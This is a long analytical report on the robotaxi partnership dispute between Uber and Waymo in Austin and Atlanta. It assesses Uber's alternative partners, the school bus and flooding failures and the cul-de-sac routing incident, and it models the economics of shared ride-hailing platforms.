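Uber's other partners are starting in similar places. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, is testing Uber's future Bay Area robotaxis in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, which are not neglected suburbs. In Las Vegas, Hyundai-backed Motional serves downtown, selected pickup points on the Strip, and shopping and entertainment areas. Its chief executive, Laura Major, said it was prioritizing places with the most demand, according to The Straits Times. That is a sensible way to start a robotaxi service, but Uber complains about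 the same business logic in Oakland.

Uber can offer Oakland human drivers today whether or not Waymo's cars are on its app. The coverage argument is weaker because Uber doesn't need profits from big cities, which Waymo could take away, to pay for service elsewhere. Sherwood News' *Uber has some autonomous ride hailing lessons for Tesla* reports that Uber's 20 largest cities bring in only 30% of its US gross bookings, the total that customers pay, and 25% of its US profits. In August, Uber said that suburbs and sparser areas were growing about one and a half times as fast as dense ones, with higher margins. Uber therefore has little reason to leave the suburbs if Waymo competes with it downtown.

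### Passengers who need help and drivers who need time

Some passengers need help from a driver. Uber mentions older people who have trouble getting into a car, riders with folding wheelchairs and people with limited use of their hands. A robotaxi can't put a wheelchair in the boot, however well it drives. Uber's app handles this reasonably well because riders can decline a Waymo. But a rider who knows they need help could equally well book a driver in an app that had no robotaxis.

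Uber also argues that a gradual change would give drivers time to adapt. Worldwide, 61% of its drivers and couriers use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week, many of them as a fallback when other work is scarce. Drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with robotaxi-only networks, earned less per hour in 2025 and spent less of their time carrying passengers. Uber found that earnings "stayed consistent" in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis shared its app with drivers.

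Phoenix is a bad example for Uber because the robotaxi network there was almost entirely outside Uber's platform, even if drivers' earnings held up. Austin and Atlanta are better examples, but Uber had only about 200 Waymos in Austin and 100 in Atlanta in December 2025 (Lung, 2025, *Uber launches robotaxis in Dallas with Avride*). Earnings may have been steady because there were so few robotaxis.

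Even on a shared platform, the transition to robotaxis could be fast. Uber's partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network over the coming years. Uber acknowledges that new jobs in depots and remote support probably won't absorb most of the drivers who lose work.

### Criticising a partner in public

While Waymo's cars were carrying Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta, Uber's executives were disparaging Waymo and robotaxis in general. In February 2026, Khosrowshahi said autonomous vehicles had "enormous potential" but were "far from capable of meeting the level of reliability" that customers expect. In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video on X of what he called a "scary" encounter with a Waymo in San Francisco. The Waymo appeared to overtake a city bus in the wrong lane and squeeze between the bus and Neppalli's car.

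Neppalli wrote "Perception ≠ judgment," apparently meaning that a car can detect everything around it and still make a bad decision. Electrek described the video alongside a Business Insider report that Uber executives were calling robotaxi-only companies "less scalable" and "less reliable" than a hybrid network.

The manoeuvre looks bad, but we can't tell from one clip how often Waymo's cars do this, or whether human drivers do it more. Neppalli also works for a competitor, Uber, which was then preparing to launch Nuro's robotaxis in the Bay Area. Making Waymo look unsafe in San Francisco could help Uber win riders there. In Austin it could hurt Uber, because a rider who has seen the video may turn down the Waymo that Uber offers them.

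Uber probably accepted that risk because it needed to reassure investors. In Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026), the consultant Grayson Brulte warned that if Waymo and Tesla ran their own networks, Uber risked "being cut out of the value chain". Khosrowshahi had just spent much of an earnings call defending his strategy. Investors are right to worry if robotaxis are reliable enough on their own, so Uber has a strong incentive to argue that robotaxis aren't.

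The same message is useful in Uber's lobbying, because city officials who worry about blackouts and jobs may be more willing to admit robotaxis if the service also includes human drivers. Uber also had less to lose by annoying Waymo than most customers do by annoying a supplier, since the contract kept Waymo's own app out of Austin and Atlanta until 2028.

The criticism may still be correct and sincere. Uber's managers know from the fatal crash in Tempe what an accident can do to a company. But they have been selective about when to raise the subject. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), less than two weeks after news of Waymo's notice, Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a terrific product" and a "very, very important partner". When the next analyst asked about regulation, he brought up robotaxis' trouble with school buses, emergency vehicles and dead traffic lights, without naming Waymo. Electrek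 wrote that Uber was trying to "have it both ways", which seems fair.

### What Uber gains and loses

Being free to bring other robotaxi companies into Austin and Atlanta should improve Uber's bargaining position. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that he didn't want to be "dependent on one partner". He said Uber had time to develop others, which would get it "attractive commercials", or better terms.

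Uber says Waymo turned down a dedicated robotaxi option in the Uber app. Uber now plans to add one "as availability and reliability improve". With several suppliers in Austin, it could sell driverless rides there as a separate product without Waymo's agreement.

However, Uber could lose about 400 working robotaxis when the contract expires in May 2028. Without robotaxis from another company, it would then have only human drivers to compete with a driverless rival.

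### The replacements one by one

Uber has agreements with more than 30 autonomous vehicle companies, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). Very few carry the public without a safety driver. The table covers the main candidates for the US, plus Wayve, as of early December 2026.

| Partner | Carrying Uber riders with no safety driver | Cars promised | Dates |
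|---|---|---|---|
| Avride | None reported | Up to 500 | No date for driverless service |
| Nuro and Lucid | None | At least 35,000 | Bay Area in early 2027, Houston later that year |
| Rivian | None | 10,000, with an option on 40,000 more | San Francisco and Miami in 2028 |
| Wayve | None reported | No figure given | London and Tokyo, both planned for 2026 |
| Motional | Yes, number not given | Hundreds, including test cars | Las Vegas since 2 December 2026 |
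| Zoox | Yes, number not given | No figure given | Las Vegas, since late 2026 |
| Nvidia and Stellantis | None reported | At least 5,000 | Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027, series production in 2028 |

Avride doesn't look ready to take over from Waymo. It began delivering Uber's food orders in Austin with pavement robots in 2024, and its robotaxis, Hyundai Ioniq 5s, joined Uber in Dallas in December 2025 with a specialist behind the wheel. In May 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes in Austin and Dallas, one of which caused a minor injury. The cars had changed lanes improperly and hit stationary objects, including a dumpster. According to *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026), all of the cars had a human monitor on board, but the monitor tried to intervene in only one case.

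Nuro is further along. It supplies the software for Lucid's Gravity, an electric SUV. In November 2026, it began testing the cars on Bay Area roads with nobody inside. Uber employees will ride before the public does. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports a fleet of 100 cars. Bloomberg Law's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported that Uber planned to open the service in 2026, but the companies have since moved the launch to the first quarter of 2027. Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, played down the delay and said the company needed to refine the product and finish getting permits.

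Whether Lucid can build the cars matters more than a delay of a few months. Uber originally ordered 20,000, a figure some coverage still used in August, but had raised the order to at least 35,000 by the spring. When an analyst asked in August whether Lucid could deliver, Khosrowshahi said Lucid's new chief executive was taking "tough" but necessary steps to cut costs, and noted that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a large investor in Uber, also backs Lucid.

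Rivian has the larger potential order but is further from carrying passengers. Uber has agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion in the carmaker, which is developing both the car and its self-driving software. The first 10,000 cars are meant for San Francisco and Miami, so riders in Austin and Atlanta may have to wait even if Rivian meets its 2028 date.

Wayve, a British developer, will be little help to Uber in either city for now. On 5 August, Uber announced that Wayve's cars had received private hire licences in London and would start service within weeks. Wayve was also due to begin a pilot in Tokyo with Nissan in the second half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026). Uber's other foreign partners include WeRide in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and Baidu in London and Dubai.

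Motional is the most encouraging recent case. It had carried Uber's customers in Las Vegas since March with a person behind the wheel, and on 2 December it began driving them without one. The service doesn't yet go to the airport or use highways, according to RTTNews' *Uber, Motional Debut Driverless Robotaxi Rides In Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox recently put its driverless vehicles on Uber in the same city, but it could one day choose its own app instead, as Waymo did.

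Nvidia is supplying a technology platform for robotaxis that other companies will build. Stellantis, the first manufacturer, plans series production for 2028, according to UNN's *Uber to create a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis based on Nvidia*. Khosrowshahi expects Nvidia-based cars in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and in 28 cities worldwide by 2028.

### Uber's targets and Waymo's fleet

Uber's targets of 700 robotaxis by the end of 2026 and 2,000 a year later are small compared with Waymo's 4,000. They may include Waymo's cars, since Uber (2026) counts fully driverless vehicles "on Uber". If the 700 includes the roughly 400 Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta, Uber's other partners would supply only about 300.

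The comparison within the US is worse for Uber. According to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, about half of the 2,000 cars are for the US, and the whole fleet will be spread over about 20 cities worldwide. That is about 100 cars per city, a third of what Waymo had in Austin in April 2026. Even if Waymo added no cars in 2027, it would end the year with about four times Uber's US total.

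Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target, because it has about 4,000 cars with less than a month to go, so the 2027 target deserves some scepticism too.

Uber's larger numbers need even more care. S&P Global reported in April that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, but according to UNN's account of the Nvidia deal, deployment would start that year. InsideEVs wrote that Uber would spend $10 billion to get 2,000 cars, which would be $5 million each. Uber described the $10 billion as investment over several years in partners, infrastructure and vehicle purchases, well beyond the first 2,000 cars. There is no deadline for the full 120,000. Uber was live in seven cities in August and aimed for as many as 15 by the end of the year, but its count includes services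 that still have a human operator in the car.

To replace Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, Uber needs roughly 400 driverless cars there by May 2028, not a fleet the size of Waymo's national one. Those 400 cars equal about 40% of the US fleet Uber hopes to have at the end of 2027, and it has already promised many of that fleet's cars to other cities. Nuro and Lucid look like Uber's best option because they have a large order and are already testing in Texas. But their Houston cars still had a human operator in November 2026, and the companies have not yet carried a member of the public without one anywhere.

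## Who was responsible for the failures in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo and Uber each complain about the part of the service that the other runs. Waymo has reportedly complained about dirty cars and poor routing, and Uber is responsible for cleaning and dispatch. Uber complains about unsafe driving and about cars that become unavailable in bad weather, both of which are Waymo's responsibility.

The public evidence supports Uber's complaints much better than Waymo's, partly because bad driving is easier to document than bad cleaning. Cameras on school buses can record bad driving, and companies have to report safety defects to the federal government, but no one has to report poor cleaning.

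### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive in northwest Atlanta told WSB-TV that groups of empty Waymos kept driving in, circling the cul-de-sac and leaving. One neighbour thought 50 had come through between six and seven the previous morning. Residents had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, but the large groups had started only in the past couple of weeks.

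The figure of 50 is one person's estimate, but video supports the general account. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes footage of more than a dozen Jaguars entering the street, turning around at the end and driving out. WSB-TV's crew saw only one Waymo, with someone in the driver's seat, but they were there in mid-morning and the residents had complained mostly about the early hours.

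Some later accounts made the incident sound like a traffic jam. In Vimal's summary of the Financial Times report, dozens of Waymos "blocked" the cul-de-sac, but the residents had mostly described cars passing through. The jam they mentioned happened after a resident put a child-safety sign in the road, which left eight Waymos stuck trying to turn around.

Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior" and did not mention Uber. It gave FOX 5 Atlanta almost the same statement, but added that it had worked with its "fleet partner" on the problem. It also said that its cars wait in busy areas to reach riders quickly, but did not explain why so many had gone to Battleview Drive.

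Reports in July were more specific about the blame. The Financial Times' unnamed sources said Uber had been responsible for routing the cars, and The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Waymo blamed Uber's routing. CleanTechnica (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the fault lay in Uber's dispatch, not in Waymo's driving software.

"Routing" can mean choosing where an empty car should wait, which Uber does, or driving it there and finding a place to stop, which Waymo's software does. The companies haven't disclosed which of them chooses the streets the car takes to get there.

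If Uber chose a waiting place on Battleview Drive, dozens of cars could have ended up there without making any driving errors. But if Uber chose a sensible place on a main road and Waymo's software used the cul-de-sac to turn around, the mistake was Waymo's. The video fits either explanation. The cars left almost immediately, perhaps because they were only passing through, or because they had been sent there to wait and found nowhere to park.

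Uber probably caused the problem, since it decides where empty cars go. Waymo's remark about its fleet partner, made two months before the dispute became public, also suggests this. But Waymo could probably have stopped the cars from entering the street whatever destination Uber gave them. It can change the maps its cars use, as it did that spring because of flooding. Residents also said they had contacted Waymo and received no response.

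A log of the destinations Uber sent to the cars would settle most of this, but neither company has released one.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. From the start of the school year in August 2025 to 20 November, the district recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymos. By mid-January 2026 it had recorded 24.

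The local television station KXAN reviewed video of 22 of the incidents and could see children in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). Atlanta's public schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). In November 2026, Reuters was still reporting older counts of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta.

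Waymo was clearly responsible in these cases. Uber can send a Waymo car down a street with a school bus on it, but only Waymo determines whether the car stops. The district's citations go to the registered owner, Waymo LLC.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem came from a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

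Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo refused.

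Those five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too soon. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five violations are therefore not evidence that the finished update failed.

The later violations are more damaging. The district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). In early December, the district had given Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes to test with. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said, "The unfortunate part is, after that,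 they had another two or three violations."

Waymo filed a software recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. In a software recall, a company files a safety defect notice with NHTSA and fixes the defect with a software update, so the cars need not go to a workshop. Waymo had finished the update in November, more than three weeks before it filed the notice. The November update and the December recall refer to the same repair, although some coverage and the district listed them as two.

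The recalled fault may also have caused only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September or later, while the district had counted 19 violations from August to mid-November. If some of the other seven had a different cause, that would help explain why Waymos kept passing buses after the update.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation in January 2026. One incident it examined involved a person's mistake as well as the car's behaviour.

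At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove on with the bus's stop arms still extended, and a car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

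The car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistance agent then gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's side of the partnership is still responsible, because remote assistance is part of how Waymo operates its cars and Waymo chose to let an agent's answer send a car past a bus.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others. When the agency opened the investigation, it expected to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That would put its conclusions in early 2027.

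Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's cars received 24 of the more than 7,000 violations that police had issued across the district by January. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The totals can't confirm this, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos and nobody has published how often either group encounters a stopped bus.

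Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which owns hundreds of cars in the city, while most people own one or two. But he has a point, because a fine corrects only one driver's behavior, while Waymo can correct its whole fleet with a single update. Waymo was still receiving violations two months after it had tried to do so.

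### The federal review of the fix

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The agency was also looking at Waymos that drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one that went the wrong way on the University of Texas campus.

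In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the company's fix was adequate. NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

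The published counts suggest the opposite of NHTSA's statement. Austin and Atlanta had reported about 25 violations by early December 2025, nearly all apparently from before the fix, and only about ten more have become public since. NHTSA may know of incidents that the two districts have not published, or it may have left out many of the early ones. It is keeping its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an anonymous blog post summarising the filing.

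The violations in December and January show that the remedy didn't fully work, although a recall query is not itself a ruling that it failed. NHTSA still has to establish whether the original fault persisted or the later incidents had other causes, such as the agent's wrong answer on 12 January.

### When Uber found out

Uber said it learned of the school bus incidents from media reports, not from Waymo, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Vimal adds that Uber contacted Waymo about the incidents in December 2025.

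Uber's complaint is plausible. The citations went to Waymo, so Uber would not have received them. According to Waymo's own chronology, it detected the first incident on 22 September and understood the cause in October. It had plenty of time to warn Uber, which was putting passengers in Waymo's cars.

However, Uber had some opportunity to find out for itself. NHTSA had opened its first investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. The public could book Waymos in that city only through Uber, which could have asked about the incident then. The contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it required Waymo to report such incidents or left the choice to Waymo.

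Uber could also have acted on the risk once it knew. The district addressed its demand for a pause during school hours only to Waymo, but Uber dispatches the cars and could presumably have left them parked at those times.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The water swept the car into Salado Creek. Uber was not involved, because Waymo takes its own bookings in San Antonio, but the same software drives the cars that Uber's customers use.

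Waymo then filed recall 26E026, which covers 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, but had put tighter weather limits on its cars and updated their maps as an interim measure. This recall is separate from the school bus recall, 25E084. Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control at intersections, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

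The interim measures did not stop Waymos from entering floodwater in Atlanta a month later, on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that its video journalist Rachael Knudsen was in one of the cars and that her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

Knudsen's Waymo first got stuck in a flooded church car park, which it had entered while trying to pull over for safety. A remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and then got out by itself. It got stuck a third time under a bridge, where it took the right lane even though the left had less water and other cars were getting through it fairly easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

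Waymo first estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. A human Uber driver picked Knudsen up in about 20, which illustrates Uber's case for having drivers available when robotaxis fail.

Waymo said that only one of its cars in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm had outpaced official warnings. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the water also arrived before Waymo's triggers for restricting service took effect. Human drivers also had trouble that afternoon, when the flood submerged several ordinary cars and the authorities closed the northbound lanes of the city's main motorway.

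The speed of the storm explains why Waymos were still on the road, but not why Knudsen's car drove into water that she could see from her seat. A service that relies on forecasts to avoid floods also needs cars that can recognise floodwater when a forecast comes late. Waymo is responsible for that, and no public evidence suggests that Uber's choice of destinations caused the problem.

### Why a safe decision can leave Uber short of cars

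Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after the storm and resumed it a week later. By 21 May it had also stopped service in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been suspended since April. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also lists Nashville.

These pauses were reasonable. Waymo knew its cars might drive into deep water, it had no permanent fix, and forecasters expected more storms. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, called a pause "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. He added that a robotaxi service can't depend on pauses forever because people still need to get around in bad weather.

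When Waymo pauses service because of rain, the timing is bad for Uber, because more people want rides then. Waymo's cars run the same software and have the same weaknesses, so Waymo may withdraw all of them at once when it decides that conditions are unsafe.

When service stops in Austin and Atlanta, Uber has to find human drivers for the roughly 7,000 rides a day that Waymo's cars probably provide there. Riders who can't get a car, or who have to pay more for one, will probably blame Uber because they booked through its app. Uber had no say in the decision to stop, and Waymo would have been held responsible for any accident if it had kept operating.

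It is unclear how much this hurts Uber. The companies have not published how many bookings failed during the pauses or how much longer riders waited. Uber has far more human drivers than Waymos nationally, and with some warning it can offer them more money to work.

Waymo couldn't have given much warning on 20 May, when the rain came before its own triggers went off. But during the following week, Uber knew that the cars were unavailable and had time to adjust. Uber's complaint about "sudden" withdrawals therefore applies better to the first hours of a storm than to the long pause afterward. Uber would have a better case if Waymo could have reported a likely return date and didn't, but neither company has disclosed what they told each other.

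Waymo also suspends service where Uber isn't involved. On 18 November 2026 it did so in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Riders there book through Waymo's own app. The pauses in Austin and Atlanta therefore seem to reflect a general limit of Waymo's technology rather than worse treatment of Uber's customers.

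Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that Waymo had ended its Atlanta pause too soon and should first have to prove that its cars could handle bad weather. Lawyers in her field have an interest in such cases, but her objection shows the difficulty Waymo faces, since returning sooner to help Uber means taking more risk with passengers.

### Dirty cars

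Only unnamed sources support Waymo's complaint about cleaning. The Financial Times reported it and other outlets repeated it. Infobae noted in November that neither company had detailed its complaints. None of these reports says how many cars were dirty, how dirty they were or how often it happened.

If the complaint is true, Uber is responsible, because it manages the fleet with Avomo. Passengers make cars dirty between depot visits, so an occasional dirty seat would not prove that Uber was doing the job poorly. Waymo would need to show that its cars in Austin and Atlanta were dirtier than those in cities where it uses other depot operators. It probably has the evidence, since it checks cleanliness with cabin cameras, but it has not published any.

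The general complaint about routing has the same weakness. The cul-de-sac incident is the only specific example that is public, and one incident can't show whether Uber regularly sends empty cars to the wrong places.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo's national crash figures look much better than its record with school buses and floods. In December 2025, Waymo claimed five times fewer injury-related crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By May 2026, Waymo's figures from 170 million driverless miles indicated that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026).

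These are Waymo's own figures, but the differences are large enough that modest errors in the comparison would not erase them. The figures suggest that Uber's customers are safer in a Waymo than they would expect from the failures in Austin and Atlanta.

The crash figures don't excuse the school bus violations, because a car can crash less often than a human driver and still illegally pass stopped school buses too often. An illegal pass that hits no one isn't counted as a crash, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it recalled. The law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks clear because children step out from behind stopped buses.

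| Failure | Company in control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cars in the Atlanta cul-de-sac | Uber for destinations, Waymo for driving | Strong that it happened, from residents' video. Moderate that Uber caused it, from its role and unnamed sources |
| Passing stopped school buses | Waymo | Very strong, from bus cameras, Waymo's recall filing and federal investigators |
| Wrong answer to a stopped car on 12 January | Waymo | Strong on the sequence of events, from the NTSB. Probable cause still undetermined |
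| Failure to tell Uber about the bus violations | Waymo | Moderate. Uber's account fits the dates, but the reporting duties are secret |
| Driving into floodwater | Waymo | Very strong, from a recall and a journalist's ride |
| Sudden withdrawals in bad weather | Waymo | Strong that they happened. Weak on how much they hurt Uber |
| Dirty cars | Uber, with Avomo | Weak, from unnamed sources only |
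| Poor routing in general | Uber for destinations, Waymo for driving | Weak, apart from the cul-de-sac |

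## Whether robotaxis earn more on a shared platform

Uber argues that Waymo's cars make more money on its platform than they would on Waymo's own app, because they spend more of the day serving riders. On Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi predicted that many robotaxi companies would join Uber once they realised that "utilization is structurally higher" there.

Utilisation matters because a robotaxi costs its owner nearly the same idle or busy. Only costs such as electricity and tyres rise with use. The owner pays for the car, its depot space and its insurance even if nobody books a ride, whereas Uber pays nothing for a human driver who goes home. In *Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, Truslow and Higgins (2026) argue that these high fixed costs make robotaxi economics quite different from those of ride-hailing with human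 drivers. Lyft, which also runs a shared platform, helped pay for the paper, though the Eno Center kept editorial control.

Demand for rides varies widely over the week. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of a Saturday's, and demand at the quietest times is about 5% of the week's peak, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026).

### An invented city

In an invented example, a city needs 1,000 cars for 4 hours of the day, 500 for 12 hours and 200 for the remaining 8, or 11,600 car-hours in total. A company with 1,000 robotaxis can meet all of this demand, but its cars are available for 24,000 hours a day, so they are busy only 48% of the time.

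Now suppose the company owns 500 robotaxis and puts them on a shared platform, where human drivers cover the rest of the peak. The robotaxis are busy for 9,600 of their 12,000 available hours, or 80%. The drivers cover the other 2,000 busy hours and stop working when the peak ends.

Suppose each busy hour brings in $30 of fares and each car costs $240 a day, equal to the fares from 8 busy hours. The shared platform charges a 20% fee.

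| Fleet | Busy hours | Utilisation | Fares | Cost of cars | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robotaxis on their own app | 11,600 | 48% | $348,000 | $240,000 | $108,000 |
| 500 robotaxis on a shared platform | 9,600 | 80% | $288,000 | $120,000 | $110,400 |
| 500 robotaxis on their own app, equally busy | 9,600 | 80% | $288,000 | $120,000 | $168,000 |

At a 20% fee, the smaller fleet on the shared platform earns slightly more than the large fleet on its own app. Before the fee, it is $60,000 ahead, which is about 21% of its fares. If the fee is above about 21%, the owner does better with 1,000 cars on its own app, even though those cars sit idle more than half the time.

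A company that is short of cars would compare earnings per car. The large fleet leaves $108 per car per day, and a car on the shared platform earns more than that until the fee reaches about 40%. By using the platform, the company could send its other 500 cars to a second city. Waymo was closer to this situation in 2024 than it is now.

### The same 500 cars without the fee

A company with its own app would do better not to buy half of the 1,000 cars, because they are needed for only 4 hours a day, when each brings in $120 and costs $240. If it ran only 500 cars and kept them as busy as the shared platform would, it would pay no fee and keep $168,000 a day.

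That result holds only if the company's own customers fill the cars and the riders it turns away at the peak come back at other times. With 500 cars, it can serve only half the demand in the four busiest hours. Some people who can't get a ride home on Saturday night will open Uber and keep using it on Monday. On a shared platform, a human driver would have picked them up.

An operator's own app can fill fewer hours than the shared platform and still earn as much. At a 20% fee, it has to fill at least 80% of the hours that the shared platform would fill, which in the example means utilisation of at least 64%. At a 10% fee, it would have to fill at least 90%. The same rule works for any fee, provided that fares and costs are the same on both apps.

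So the crux is how many rides Waymo's own app would lose compared with Uber's, and whether that loss is larger than the fee.

### What the research models add

Vehicles on a busier network spend less time between rides, an advantage of a shared platform that the example leaves out. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models this effect with a fixed fleet of robotaxis, a flexible pool of drivers and uncertain demand. Robotaxis and drivers either share one dispatch platform or use separate ones, and the robotaxis belong either to a single company or to competing ones.

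Every car in the model is waiting for a request, driving to a pickup or carrying a rider. In their *Online appendix for "Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride-Hailing"*, Lian and van Ryzin write the number of cars needed as

n = s + d(t₁ + t₂), with t₁ = a·s⁻ʳ

where s is the number of waiting cars, d the number of rides requested per hour, t₁ the time to reach a rider and t₂ the length of the trip. The constant a sets the scale of pickup times, and r measures how quickly they fall as more cars wait nearby. Having more waiting cars shortens pickups but leaves more of the fleet idle. At the best balance between the two, the time a car spends waiting and driving to pickups, per ride, shrinks in proportion to d raised to the power −r/(1+r).

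Some of the appendix's numerical examples set r at 0.4. With that value, doubling the number of rides cuts the unproductive time per ride by about 18%, which would raise a fleet's utilisation from 60% to about 65%. A 20% fee would more than cancel that gain. Raising utilisation from 60% to 78%, an improvement of 30%, would take about 20 times as many rides.

In the model, this benefit of scale is the only advantage of sharing a platform. When Lian and van Ryzin set r to zero, so that pickup times don't depend on how many cars are waiting, shared and separate platforms give the same results.

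The main finding is that a shared platform always lowers riders' fares compared with a market that has only human drivers. Separate platforms can raise fares if one company owns all the robotaxis and small changes in pay bring many drivers in or out. This happens because drivers on a separate platform have fewer riders to share, so they wait longer between trips and need a higher fare for each one. Competition between robotaxi companies lowers fares in every scenario where the shared platform does. These results support Uber's claim that hybrid networks are good for riders, but lower fares are not obviously good for Waymo.

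Freund, Lobel and Zhao, in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, modelled four arrangements and found a problem that Uber's argument leaves out. In the arrangement that resembles Austin and Atlanta, a robotaxi company and independent drivers both bring their own cars to an open platform. Drivers leave if they get too little work, so the platform has a reason to give them rides that idle robotaxis could have served. The robotaxi company expects this and supplies fewer cars. Of the four arrangements, only a robotaxi company's own platform without human drivers avoids this problem.

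They propose a usage commitment, in which the platform promises to keep the robotaxis busy. With this commitment, the open platform becomes more efficient than a robotaxi-only platform or one that leases the cars. Uber gives Waymos priority for nearby requests, but the contract is secret, so it is unclear whether it guarantees them a certain number of rides.

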